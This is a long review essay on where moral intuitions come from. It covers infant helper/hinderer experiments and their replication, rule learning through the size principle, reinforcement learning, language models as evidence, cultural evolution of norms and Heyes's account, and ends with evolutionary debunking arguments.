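If children acquire their moral responses from experience, very young babies should have few of them. In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published an experiment that seemed to show otherwise. Babies watched a wooden character try and fail to climb a steep hill. Then either a "helper" pushed it up from below or a "hinderer" pushed it back down. After the babies had seen both events several times, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies reached at random, the first result would occur in about one in 4,000 experiments and the second in about one in 500.

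When the climber reached the top of the hill, it bounced and made a rattling noise, and the babies might simply have liked the character they had seen along with the bouncing. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf and colleagues, 2012) tested this by varying where the climber bounced. When it bounced only at the top, ten-month-olds tended to choose the helper, and when it bounced only at the bottom, they tended to choose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, they had no preference.

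Hamlin replied in 2015, in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, that babies have to understand what the climber is trying to do before they can see that anyone has helped it. The climber's eyes were fixed uphill in her original shows but moved freely in the later videos, which may have hidden its goal. She found that babies preferred the helper when the climber kept looking towards the top, even without any bouncing. Her defence is reasonable, but it means the effect depends on details that other researchers could easily get wrong.

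Other researchers had trouble repeating the results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a puppet show in which the main character tries to open a box. Hamlin and Wynn had found that 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper in this show, but the new groups of babies did not choose it significantly more often than chance. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

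In a 2018 meta-analysis of the existing experiments, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that about 68 per cent of infants chose the helpful character. The figure fell to 64 per cent after a correction for publication bias, which arises because researchers are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. Such corrections are rough, because nobody knows how many negative results went unpublished.

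*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, avoided this problem by fixing its method and analysis in advance. The project, known as ManyBabies 4, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed the 567 who met its criteria, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the version with a climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed an object with no face, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50 per cent or from the other.

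Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the climber, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than about six percentage points. A result of 49 per cent is therefore hard to reconcile with a true rate of 64 per cent in this experiment. The earlier studies probably overestimated how strongly babies prefer the helper in the hill scene, or how early that preference appears.

The replication does not settle whether babies prefer helpers in general. Michael Frank, who co-authored it, argues in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that the original finding may have been a false positive, but that the new videos may also have been poor, perhaps because they were too fast. All 37 laboratories used the same videos, so testing more babies could not have corrected a fault in them. He adds that if the effect is real, the experts who planned the study together still did not know how to produce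 it. An effect that researchers cannot reliably produce is weak support for any theory.

Hamlin has since studied much younger babies. *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an interview on the podcast *It's Innate*, discusses her study in *Nature Communications*, in which five-day-olds preferred events where one character helped another to events where one hindered another. Babies that young have had little time to learn what helping is, so the result would be hard to explain by learning. But they also cannot reach for things, so researchers have to infer a preference from where they look, and a baby may look longer at one event because the movements in it are easier to follow.

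Even babies who understand helping may not be judging it. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, a study from April 2026, argues that infants explain an act of help by the helper's relationship to the one it helped rather than by the helper's character. In its first experiment, infants watched one character help another push a boulder up a hill, and a third push them both back down. If a baby concludes that the helper is fond of the climber, she has learned something useful about who will look after whom, but she has no particular reason to want the helper for herself. This might be why so many babies do not choose the helper.

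None of these experiments tests the moral grammar directly, because none compared babies' reactions to harm caused as a means and harm caused as a side effect, or to causing harm and allowing it. A strong preference for helpers would have been evidence that some part of morality is inborn, such as a liking for kind individuals, but a child could be born with that liking and still learn every principle she later applies. Likewise, five-year-olds could have inborn principles even though 37 laboratories failed to find the preference in babies.

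### Learning a rule from examples

Anyone who thinks children learn these principles has to explain how they do it without being told them. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols, Kumar and colleagues reject the views that emotions or an inborn grammar produce moral distinctions. They suggest that children use the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words.

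Suppose a friend on the phone has two dice, one four-sided and one eight-sided. She picks one, rolls it three times, and reads out a 3, a 1 and a 4. Either die could have produced these numbers, but the eight-sided one would probably have produced something above 4 by now, so she is more likely to be rolling the four-sided one. In general, when two hypotheses fit all the examples, the size principle favours the one that allows fewer possibilities, and does so more strongly with each example.

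The same reasoning can distinguish acts from omissions. Suppose a new girl at a nursery works out that there is a rule about the rabbit hutch, which has four doors, but doesn't know what the rule is. It might be a narrow rule, "do not open a door", which a child can break in four ways, one for each door. Or it might be a wider rule, "do not let a door be open", which a child can break in eight ways, by opening any of the four doors or by finding any of them open and leaving it open. The girl then sees a teacher scold three children, each for opening a door.

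If each violation of a rule is equally likely to come up, the chance of all three examples is (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1/512, under the wide one. The examples are eight times as likely under the narrow rule. If the girl began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 89 per cent confident that the rule forbids only opening doors, even though nobody has told her that leaving a door open is allowed. If the teacher later scolds someone for walking past an open door, the girl should give up the narrow rule at once, because it does not cover that case.

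Nichols and colleagues gave people examples of violations of made-up rules and then asked them about new cases. When all the examples involved someone producing an outcome, people tended to conclude that the rule did not forbid allowing it. When the examples included someone who had allowed the outcome, they concluded that the rule forbade both. Transcripts of adults talking to young children also suggested that the violations adults mention are nearly always things somebody did, not things somebody allowed. A child with ordinary parents would then have plenty of evidence for rules that forbid producing an outcome but not allowing it.

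One result did not fit the size principle as well. People drew the narrow conclusion after a single example, which should have made the narrow rule only twice as likely as the wide one. This could reflect an inborn bias towards rules about acts, but Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest instead that people have learned what rules are usually like. Someone who draws marbles from several bags and finds that each bag contains only one colour will conclude from a single red marble that a new bag is all red. Philosophers call her general belief that each bag contains only one colour an overhypothesis. Similarly, someone who has learned hundreds of rules about acts can guess that the next rule will be about acts. If so, people who have just learned several wide rules should be readier to expect another, and Ayars and Nichols found evidence that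 they are.

In *Rational rules*, the book that develops this programme, Nichols applies statistical learning to further features of moral systems, including the principle that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. But the participants in these experiments were adults who had spent their lives learning rules, many of which were about acts. The experiments may show how a good learner could acquire the distinction, but they are weaker evidence of how children do acquire it.

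The girl in the nursery also has to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the teacher's examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. A child who opens a door makes a noise and draws attention, but a child who walks past an open one does not. If the teacher never notices omissions, she will scold children only for opening doors, even if the rule is wide and also forbids leaving them open. Each example would then be just as likely under either rule, so the girl could not work out from any number of examples which rule is in force. A learner who ignored this would still conclude that the rule was narrow, but the examples would not support her conclusion.

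The model also assumes that the girl can tell opening a door from leaving it open, and that she treats this as a difference a rule might depend on. A defender of moral grammar could say that this ability is the inborn part of morality. Nichols can reply that children need the same distinction to understand who did what in situations unrelated to morality. On Prinz's definition, a capacity with so many uses would not count as a moral faculty.

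It is harder to explain how children would learn to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. A rule against harming people as a means covers fewer acts than a rule against knowingly harming them at all, so the size principle would favour it if every example involved harm as a means. But adults also scold children for side effects, as when a boy knocks his sister over because he is running to get the ball first. A child should conclude from this that both kinds of harm are wrong, which is roughly what adults think, and would still need some other reason to think that harm as a means is worse. People also think, in Switch, that a side effect as serious as a death can be acceptable, and it is hard to say which examples would teach a child that.

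Even a complete model of this kind would start from the rules that adults already enforce. It would not explain how communities came to have so many rules about acts, which is a question about cultural evolution.

### Learning that an act feels wrong

Cushman, who had worked with Hauser on the comparison with grammar, later proposed in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) that people learn to dislike certain acts much as animals learn to avoid a shock. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett made a similar proposal in *Models of morality* the same year. Both drew on reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment.

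Researchers distinguish two ways of choosing. In model-based choice, a person imagines what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best result. In model-free choice, she relies on the value she has attached to an action because of how it turned out before. Model-free choice is faster, but it doesn't account for what is different this time, so someone who has moved house may find herself driving to her old address.

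A simple rule describes how the value changes. If *V* is the value someone attaches to an action, and *r* is how good or bad the result is this time, the new value is

*V* + α(*r* − *V*)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, says how fast she learns. Suppose a boy starts with no feeling about pushing people, so *V* is 0, and α is 0.2. Each time he pushes someone, the other child cries and his mother is angry, which is worth −10 to him. After the first push, *V* is −2. After the second it is −3.6, and after the third about −4.9. By the time he is grown up, the thought of pushing somebody may be unpleasant whatever the push would achieve.

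This account would explain the difference between Switch and Footbridge well. Thinking about results favours saving the five in both cases, but pushing people has often led to bad results, while flipping a switch rarely has. The account may also explain why omissions seem less bad. A child who fails to feed a goldfish is doing something else, such as sitting on the sofa or playing outside, which she has done many times without any fish dying. The bad feeling therefore has no particular action to attach to.

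*Simulating Murder*, a 2012 experiment by Cushman and other colleagues, supports the idea that the feeling attaches to the act. Participants performed pretend acts of violence, such as hitting an experimenter's artificial leg with a hammer or firing a fake gun at him. They knew the acts were harmless, but their blood vessels narrowed (a sign of stress) more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements without pretending to hurt anyone.

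Prinz's discussion of psychopaths fits this account too. He points out that their problems extend well beyond a poor grasp of moral rules, which some researchers took as evidence of a separate moral faculty that had failed to develop. Psychopaths are also slow to learn to fear things, startle less than other people, and have trouble recognising sadness, anger and disgust in faces. If children learn that harming people is wrong partly through unpleasant emotions, someone who hardly has such emotions will learn it badly.

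But people object to many acts they have no such experience of. Hardly anyone has learned through punishment not to divert a boxcar round a loop, yet people accept sacrificing one person less often in Loop than in Switch. Cushman suggests that a bad feeling can attach to a step in a plan as well as to a movement, and in Loop hitting the one person is such a step. Crockett also proposes an inborn tendency to hold back from whatever predicts something bad, which may stop people thinking a plan through past the point where it involves harm. These proposals bring the account closer to Mikhail's, because the mind again has to work out what is a means to what before it can react.

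The account also faces the moralization problem that Wolf raised about incest. A learned aversion may explain why Footbridge feels worse than Switch, but it does not by itself explain how that feeling becomes a judgement about how everyone should act.

### Language models as evidence

In its strongest version, the argument for an inborn moral grammar is that no general-purpose learner could learn from examples to make moral distinctions such as the one between acts and omissions. Language models bear on this claim because they begin without any moral principles. Engineers train them to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train them further on examples and ratings of good answers. If a model can learn to distinguish acts from omissions this way, a learner does not need an inborn moral grammar to do so.

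Models do seem to make this distinction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would have better results. But part of this came from a tendency to answer "no", so many models reversed their advice when the question was worded the other way round. The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably came from this training. If they are right, people shaped the models' preference for inaction by choosing which answers to encourage, and the models did not simply absorb it from ordinary text.

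Delphi, an earlier AI system, had far more explicit moral instruction. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, as they describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). Delphi could then judge many situations it had not been trained on, which is some evidence that a learner can extend moral judgements to new cases from examples alone. But no parent could comment on 1.7 million acts, since that would take more than 46 years at a hundred a day.

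Language models are also trained on much more language than any child hears. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on realistic amounts of language, estimate that a child has encountered roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about 150,000 times as much. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about what someone could learn from a child's limited evidence, so the success of models trained on far more evidence does not refute it.

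The models' training text also includes law codes, advice columns, and many discussions of the trolley problem, none of which a five-year-old has read. Some of those discussions state the principle of double effect and work through Footbridge as an example, so a model may answer correctly because the explanation was in its training text. Nearly all of the text also comes from people who already draw these distinctions. If they do so because of an inborn grammar, a model could learn to reproduce the grammar's results without having the grammar itself.

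In other respects a child's evidence is better than a language model's. When she pushes someone, she sees him fall and cry, and her father is cross with her within seconds. She also knows how it feels to be pushed. Adults adapt what they say to what she has just done, while most of a model's training text is not a response to anything the model did. A child may therefore need far fewer examples than a model, even if neither has any inborn moral principles.

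A better test would use a model that had learned only from the sort of speech young children hear, with no discussions of moral theory. Researchers could then give it new cases that differ only in whether a harm is a means or a side effect. If it judged them as five-year-olds do, it would be much harder to argue that children's experience is too poor to teach the distinction. If it failed, the reason might be that children have an inborn moral grammar, or that words are a small part of what they learn from.

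## Explanations from cultural evolution

Theories of cultural evolution explain why adults have the rules they pass on to children by examining how rules change over many generations. Suppose that 60 per cent of adults in a fishing village share a good catch with crews that caught little, and the rest keep what they catch. A century later, almost everyone shares. Several social processes could have produced this result without any change in the villagers' genes.

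### How a norm spreads

If each child copied one adult at random, about 60 per cent of the next generation would share too. But people may also have a conformity bias, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes as a tendency to adopt what most others in the community do. Suppose each child watches three adults at random and does what most of them do. If *p* is the fraction of adults who share, the fraction of children who will grow up to share is

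*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Here *p*³ is the chance that all three adults share, and 3*p*²(1 − *p*) is the chance that exactly two do. Starting from 0.6, the fraction rises to about 0.65 after one generation and 0.97 after five. Starting from 0.4, it falls to about 0.03 after five generations. Conformity can therefore make a common norm nearly universal within a village, but it prevents a rare one from catching on.

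Prestige bias, a tendency to copy people of high standing, can help a rare norm begin to spread. If the most admired skipper shares his catch, younger men may share theirs, even if nobody else does. They may also copy habits that had nothing to do with his success. Something similar may happen in other species. Monsó and Moore, in *Normative expectations in Human and Non-Human Animals*, mention a group of chimpanzees who copied a high-ranking female's practice of putting grass in her ear.

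Punishment keeps people following a norm when they would otherwise gain by breaking it. Suppose sharing means giving up 10 fish, but neighbours notice half of those who don't share and later refuse them help worth 30 fish. Someone who doesn't share then loses 15 fish on average, so he is better off sharing. The same threat would work if the rule were to throw 10 fish back into the sea. Punishment can therefore explain why a norm lasts even if the norm benefits no one. Punishing others also takes effort, so we need to explain why people do it, though gossip and disapproving looks take very little.

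Competition between groups is more likely to favour useful norms. Villages that share may survive bad seasons in which others starve, and they may then grow, conquer their neighbours, attract migrants or find imitators. Villages must stay different long enough for this to happen, and conformity and punishment make that possible by pressing newcomers to adopt local ways. Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe groups that cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in house-building and rituals. So norms can differ even where the natural environment is the same. It is harder to show that groups with more cooperative norms displaced the others, and researchers disagree about how much such competition has mattered.

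### How a norm can become universal

A norm could in principle reach every society through culture, without any gene for it. Every society might have inherited it from a common ancestral community, along with other customs. Societies might have borrowed it from one another, as they borrowed crops and alphabets. Or they might have invented it separately because they faced the same problem. For example, people who live by hunting may start sharing meat wherever success depends on luck.

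A norm's history affects which societies share it. If societies inherited a norm from a common ancestor, those that speak related languages should have similar versions of it. If they borrowed it, the similarities should follow trade and migration instead. If they invented it separately, it should be common wherever people face the problem it solves, even among unrelated societies with no contact. These patterns may be hard to find for a norm that exists everywhere, because there are no societies without it to compare.

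Common descent and borrowing also make it hard to count independent cases. Suppose a researcher finds that 20 societies that trade with outsiders condemn cheating strangers, and that 20 societies that don't trade do not condemn it. If the trading societies all descend from one people and the others all descend from another, the researcher may have only two independent cases rather than 40, and the link between trade and morality could be a coincidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. It also affects the survey of 60 societies.

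Researchers can allow for the problem in their statistics. In *Market exposure and human morality*, the economist Benjamin Enke (2023) studied 943 societies. Because related societies may resemble each other, he grouped them into 75 language subfamilies when he calculated his margins of error. He got similar results when he allowed for resemblance between nearby societies. Such corrections make researchers less likely to mistake a coincidence for a pattern, but they don't show which of the three histories produced the norm.

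### An inherited psychology for norms

In the most influential account, which the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006, culture supplies the content of norms and genes supply two mental mechanisms, one for acquiring norms and one for acting on them. They define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which people follow for its own sake, whether or not a law or institution backs it.

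Suppose a girl sees her uncle scolded for eating before the elders. Her acquisition mechanism uses the scolding to identify a norm that people must wait for the elders, and passes it to the execution mechanism, which stores the rule and detects when it applies. The execution mechanism also motivates her to wait at the next meal and to punish her brother if he does not. On this account, every society has norms because people everywhere share these mechanisms, and the norms differ because people are scolded for different things in different societies.

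Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich developed the evolutionary side of this view in 2011. Once communities enforced norms, people who were slow to learn them would have suffered for it, so natural selection would have favoured people who learned and followed norms readily. On this view, culture came first and changed which genes were selected.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. Norms exist in every known society, including isolated ones, and govern matters important to reproduction, such as food and marriage. Children pick them up early. Three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object one way will tell a puppet "No, it does not go like this!" when it uses the object differently, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish someone who divided things unequally between others. Adults seem to follow norms even when they expect nothing in return. They tip in restaurants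 they will never visit again, and give money to anonymous strangers in experiments they know they will take part in only once.

### Heyes's alternative

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that this evidence can be explained without inborn mechanisms specific to norms. On her account, children begin with general-purpose abilities that many animals share, such as learning from reward. They later learn from other people to think in terms of norms, much as they learn to read. She calls a mental process learned this way a cognitive gadget.

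Heyes starts from three behaviours: complying with norms, enforcing them, and commenting on them. Young children only comply and enforce. Her example is a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult comes in. At first the child stands because adults smile at her for it. After enough repetitions, the feeling of standing up becomes pleasant in itself, and she no longer needs the smiles. A child can therefore learn to follow a norm for its own sake.

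Enforcement can begin just as simply. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises. A child who sees someone behave oddly may feel uncomfortable and be unfriendly to them. The unfriendliness discourages the odd behaviour, even if the child has no rule in mind and doesn't mean to punish anyone.

Children's thinking becomes specifically normative when they grasp that other people expect certain behaviour of them. Heyes thinks they develop this understanding mainly through conversation, using general abilities to reason and to think about other minds. They also learn to interpret vague bad feelings as guilt, shame or indignation. Communities whose ways of thinking about norms worked well passed them on to more people, so cultural selection shaped these ways of thinking as well as the rules themselves.

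Heyes accepts most of the observations behind the standard account but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. Societies with similar problems and similar general abilities could have arrived at norms separately. This is easier to believe because their norms are not exactly the same. Reading is also important in many societies, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a mechanism for reading. Children could learn norms early in development because they have plenty of chances to do so. Adults in many societies teach infants to share, and they also reveal their attitudes in casual remarks.

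Heyes explains the protests at the puppet in the same way. The child has just seen the adult's version, so the puppet's version comes as an unpleasant surprise, and she has learned that "No!" and "Stop!" change what people do. Heyes suggests testing this by first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If she is right, they should then protest when the puppet copies the adult. Until someone does this experiment, her explanation is only a possibility. One weakness is that the children saw the action only once, which gave it little time to become familiar. But a single demonstration is also poor evidence that the adult was following a rule, which is a problem for the view that the children were enforcing one.

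The evidence about punishment has changed more since 2006. In laboratory games, adults pay to punish people who break norms, even when the offender will never find out. Researchers have found that outside the laboratory, Westerners rarely make sacrifices to punish on behalf of others when nobody is watching. People in small-scale societies rarely do so either, unless someone has seriously harmed them or their relatives. Heyes suspects that players in the games are partly trying to impress the experimenter. If so, people want to punish for its own sake less than the games suggest.

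Heyes also points out that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it was not allowed. Adults in 30 European countries tended to see questionable acts, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable if they thought them more common. This would be surprising if people had a separate mechanism that stored only what others approve of. A defender of the standard account could say that what most people do is usually a good guide to what they approve of, but Heyes considers this an excuse unless someone can say when such a mistake would have been useful.

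Her evidence that culture builds normative thinking is less direct. Children who often use words like "must" and "should" tend to have parents who do too. Children aged 10 to 15 made more progress in reasoning about moral dilemmas if their parents and friends asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood. She also cites the link between schooling and Kohlberg's stages. But parents who talk a lot about right and wrong also pass on their genes, and schooling may mainly improve people's explanations of judgements they would have made anyway.

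Critics of cognitive gadgets in general object that, even if normative thinking began as a cultural invention, natural selection should since have made it inborn by favouring people who needed less help to learn it. Heyes answers that this would have brought little advantage if children could already learn it easily and reliably from others. She also draws a comparison with the fear of snakes, which researchers once thought depended on a special kind of learning. People notice snakes readily, but a learned fear of snakes fades as quickly as a learned fear of flowers. Selection seems to have changed what people attend to without changing how they learn. The comparison shows that selection need not produce a specialised mechanism, though norms could still be an exception.

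### Objections to Heyes

Monsó and Moore think Heyes faces a dilemma about animals. If compliance and enforcement are enough for an animal to have norms, then many simple animals may have them. Female fruit flies that see another female mate with a male of a certain colour come to prefer males of that colour, and the preference can spread into a local tradition. It seems odd to call this a norm. But if commentary is also necessary, then Heyes has assumed, rather than shown, that creatures without language can't have norms.

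Their other objection concerns the origin of normative language. Heyes says that children learn to think normatively by hearing remarks such as "Your behaviour is inappropriate", which appeal to a standard that applies to both speakers. "I do not like your behaviour", by contrast, reports only one person's feelings. Monsó and Moore ask where the normative remarks first came from. Defenders of the standard account can answer that people already had an inborn grasp of norms and put it into words. Heyes cannot give this answer, so her account seems to presuppose the normative ideas it was supposed to explain.

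Heyes answered in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022), which she wrote before her article appeared in print. She accepts that animals can have norms in a minimal sense, but only if they both comply with them and enforce them. Vervet monkeys who join a new group and adopt its food preferences would qualify if the existing members rewarded them for it or punished them for eating something else. The flies would not meet this standard by copying alone.

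Heyes concedes more on language. She agrees that her account needs to say much more about how normative language produces normative thought, but thinks it can do so without a theory of how language itself evolved. This is fair, since language could be inborn even if normative thinking is not, but it doesn't explain how the first person came to say "inappropriate" when everyone else was saying "I don't like it". Perhaps people's tendency to confuse the common with the right could help here. If people already felt uneasy about unusual behaviour, a remark such as "we don't do that here" might have come to express a demand as well as a fact. This is a guess, and Heyes does not offer it.

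The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that people may think about norms with the same reasoning they use for everything else, which would leave no special way of thinking for culture to have built. Heyes admits that he may be right, and that most of the relevant experiments tested Westerners on the Wason card task. Jonathan Birch objected that she had neglected the feeling of being under an obligation. Heyes agreed that she had said too little about it, but she doubted that the feeling is distinctive. She notices in herself a general sense of conflict, like the one she has when she can't decide whether to change queues in a supermarket. Neither she nor Birch has shown what most people feel, so this part of the felt authority of morality remains unexplained.

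The philosophers Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, suspect that both sides expect norms to have too uniform an explanation. They think that different norms, and even the same norm in different people, may depend on different mental processes. One person may keep a promise out of habit, another for fear of gossip, and a third because she has accepted a rule about promises. If they are right, evidence that some norms depend on general learning would not show that all of them do.

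### Markets, gods and families

Whatever people inherit, cultural evolution implies that their moral judgements should depend on how their society is organised. Enke tested this for trade. Some theorists expect markets to favour fairness and trust towards people in general, because traders must deal with strangers. People who produce mostly with relatives and neighbours can rely on loyalty instead.

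Enke used folktales to study societies that no longer exist. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, such as recurring episodes or images, and recorded which societies had each one. Enke measured the importance of markets in a society by counting how many of 30 concepts related to trade and money appeared in its motifs. He measured morality similarly. For example, his score for moral universalism rises with concepts such as justice and tolerance and falls with concepts such as family and obedience.

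Societies whose folklore dealt more with markets also had folklore that dealt more with the moral themes Enke expected. A markets score one standard deviation higher went with scores that were higher by 0.29 standard deviations for helpfulness, 0.41 for trust, 0.40 for universalism, and 0.44 for guilt, shame and anger. The pattern held among societies within the same modern country, and among neighbours less than 100 kilometres apart. It does not seem to reflect modernisation in general, because societies whose folklore dealt more with education scored lower on universalism.

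The direction of cause is harder to establish, since people who trust strangers may be more willing to trade with them. Enke therefore looked at differences in trade that probably did not come from morality. People had more opportunity to trade if they lived near old trade routes or in areas with varied vegetation, where neighbours produced different things. Using only the differences in trade predicted by these conditions, he found that trade still correlated with all four moral scores. The estimates for universalism were between 1.32 and 1.80, more than three times as large as before. When he compared only societies within the same country, however, the estimate for trust was no longer distinguishable from zero.

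This method works only if trade routes affected morality through markets alone. Enke acknowledges this assumption, but there is reason to doubt it. Merchants carried religions such as Islam along the same routes, and his moral scores were also higher in societies that believed in a moralising god. Some of the apparent effect of trade may therefore come from religion. Like the word counts across 256 societies, his scores do not distinguish praise from blame, so a single tale about a dishonest merchant could raise a society's score for both markets and fairness. Enke calls his causal conclusion tentative, which seems right.

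Many theorists argue that religion plays a similar role, because people cooperate better if they believe that a god watches them and punishes wrongdoing. *Religion and Morality* suggests that such beliefs might arise because people easily sense that somebody is there, even when they see nobody. Communities may then have turned this sense into stories about gods who care how people behave.

In *Gods are watching and so what?*, Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023) tested whether a god's moral concerns affect cooperation at up to 15 sites, including villages in Fiji, Vanuatu and Tanzania. They asked people to list what angers a locally important god, and calculated what proportion of each list concerned harm or benefit to others. Between 1,028 and 1,077 people took part in each version of two games.

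In one game, a player had 30 coins and two cups, one for himself and one for an anonymous person of his religion who lived far away. For each coin, he mentally chose a cup and then rolled a die with two outcomes. One outcome meant he should put the coin in the cup he had chosen, and the other meant he should put it in the second cup. Nobody else could know his choice, so he could cheat without being caught. But an honest player would put about 15 coins in each cup on average, and 10 or fewer in the stranger's cup only about one time in 20, so the researchers could detect cheating across a group without identifying individual cheaters. In the other game, players divided 10 coins as they liked. Both games also had a version in which players divided the coins between a local person and the distant one.

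Bendixen and colleagues found no reliable evidence across the games that people were fairer if they thought their god cared more about morality. Lang and colleagues had earlier analyzed data from the same project and found a small but consistent link between giving and belief in a god who watches and punishes. Perhaps people who feel watched behave better whatever the god cares about. But the researchers had chosen gods known locally for caring about how people treat each other, so someone who didn't list morality among the god's concerns may have thought it too obvious to mention. A survey also can't show that belief causes generosity, though an experiment among the Ik of Uganda found that people gave more to a needy stranger from their community after a reminder of supernatural punishment.

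Henrich and colleagues argue that the Church's bans on cousin marriage, polygamy and concubinage broke up the large kin groups on which Europeans had depended, so people had to deal more with non-relatives and developed norms of impartiality and individual choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that measures of how strongly kinship organises a society correlate with conformity and individualism. As with markets, these correlations are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. Galton's problem also applies again, because European societies have much in common besides the Church.

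Children seem to begin taking part in normative behaviour at about the same early age everywhere, but some differences between societies appear soon afterwards. In one comparison that Heyes cites, Chinese children preferred by the age of three to help those who had helped others, and German children did so by five. By nine, children in different societies have different views of what counts as a fair share. This pattern would fit an inborn readiness to learn norms, which children everywhere apply to different examples. It would fit general learning equally well, since children everywhere also start talking and playing with others at similar ages.

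### Cultural selection of moral theories

The studies above concern which norms people hold. Crockett, Kim and Shin (2024) suggest in *Intuitive Theories and the Cultural Evolution of Morality* that culture also selects the theories people use to reach moral judgements. An intuitive theory is a set of assumptions, which people may never have put into words, about matters such as what makes an act wrong or what an act reveals about someone's character. These theories differ from person to person, and people can change them by learning from others.

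Crockett and colleagues propose that a theory is more likely to spread if it is easy to use or improves the reputation of those who use it. The theory that doing harm is worse than allowing it saves effort, because a person who uses it can ignore most of the harm she might have prevented. It may also make her look trustworthy. In the study of the Trapdoor dilemma, people who refused to sacrifice one person to save others seemed more generous than they turned out to be in economic games. A theory could spread for both reasons whether or not it was true.

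This proposal has supporting evidence, but nobody has yet tracked a moral theory through a population to see why it spread. Crockett and colleagues also leave open whether such theories help or hinder people in improving their norms.

### What the rival explanations predict

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main source of an intuition, but most researchers now combine the explanations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, even those who believe in an inborn moral sense think cultural learning elaborates it.

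| | Inborn content | Individual learning | Cultural evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of onset | Early and similar everywhere, before children have had relevant experience | Once a child has had enough experience, so earlier for some children than others | After contact with local norms, with societies diverging as children grow up |
| Variation | Small, at least in the central content | Mostly between individuals with different experiences | Mostly between societies, following descent, contact and shared problems |
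| Response to new institutions | Behaviour may change, but the intuition stays | Changes in people whose own rewards and punishments change | Changes over generations, also reaches people with no direct experience, and may outlast the institution |
| Resistance to argument | High, even in people who reject the intuition | High until new experience replaces the old | Lower if people hold it as an explicit rule, high once it is automatic |

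When people cling to a judgement after their reasons run out, as they do over Julie and Mark, that does not show that the judgement is inborn. Heyes compares normative thinking to driving, which takes effort at first and later becomes automatic. In the same way, a rule that someone learned from others can become an intuition that she cannot explain or shake off.

The duty to help kin probably has the largest inborn component. Five-year-olds help family members more than friends or strangers, and ethnographers have found no society that condemns helping kin. But by that age, children might have learned to favour the people who feed them and play with them. Culture seems to have more effect on who counts as family and how much a person owes them than on whether the duty exists. If Henrich is right about the Church, an institution can shrink this duty considerably without abolishing it.

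Fairness looks more cultural in its details. By age nine, children in different societies have different ideas of a fair share. Partner choice can explain why people everywhere care about shares, but not how they weigh effort against equality. The effect of institutions is less clear. Heyes describes research in which people who had lived or played games under institutions that effectively punished selfishness gave more to others afterwards, but were no more likely to punish people who gave little. They seem to have picked up a habit of giving, as individual learning predicts, rather than a new conviction that everyone ought to give.

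The distinction between acts and omissions is the hardest to classify as inborn or learned. Five- and six-year-olds already draw it, which is consistent with an inborn principle, but by that age they have also heard many rules about acts. The size principle shows how they could have learned the distinction from those rules, and Heyes lists it among the learned rules that become automatic. Studies of how the distinction varies between societies would be the most useful evidence. France and Germany punish people who fail to help someone in serious danger, while English law generally does not. If culture maintains the distinction, people who grew up under a duty to rescue should see less difference between killing and letting die, even in cases that the law does not cover.

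## Whether an evolutionary origin undermines all moral beliefs

Whether genes, experience or custom taught people that they should help their sisters, none of these explanations depends on whether they really should. Kin selection, for example, would explain the feeling just as well if sisters had no special claim on anyone. Some philosophers infer that nobody is justified in believing any moral claim. This is global debunking, which targets all moral beliefs, whereas selective debunking targets only some of them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

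1. Natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs.
2. It did so without regard to whether those beliefs were true.
3. Beliefs formed in this way are unjustified unless they have independent support.
4. Moral beliefs have no independent support.
5. So moral beliefs are unjustified.

The second premise does not follow from the first, because selection can favour accurate beliefs, as it did with eyesight. An off-track process, by contrast, would yield the same belief whether or not it was true. Debunkers therefore have to show that moral beliefs helped our ancestors for some reason other than their truth.

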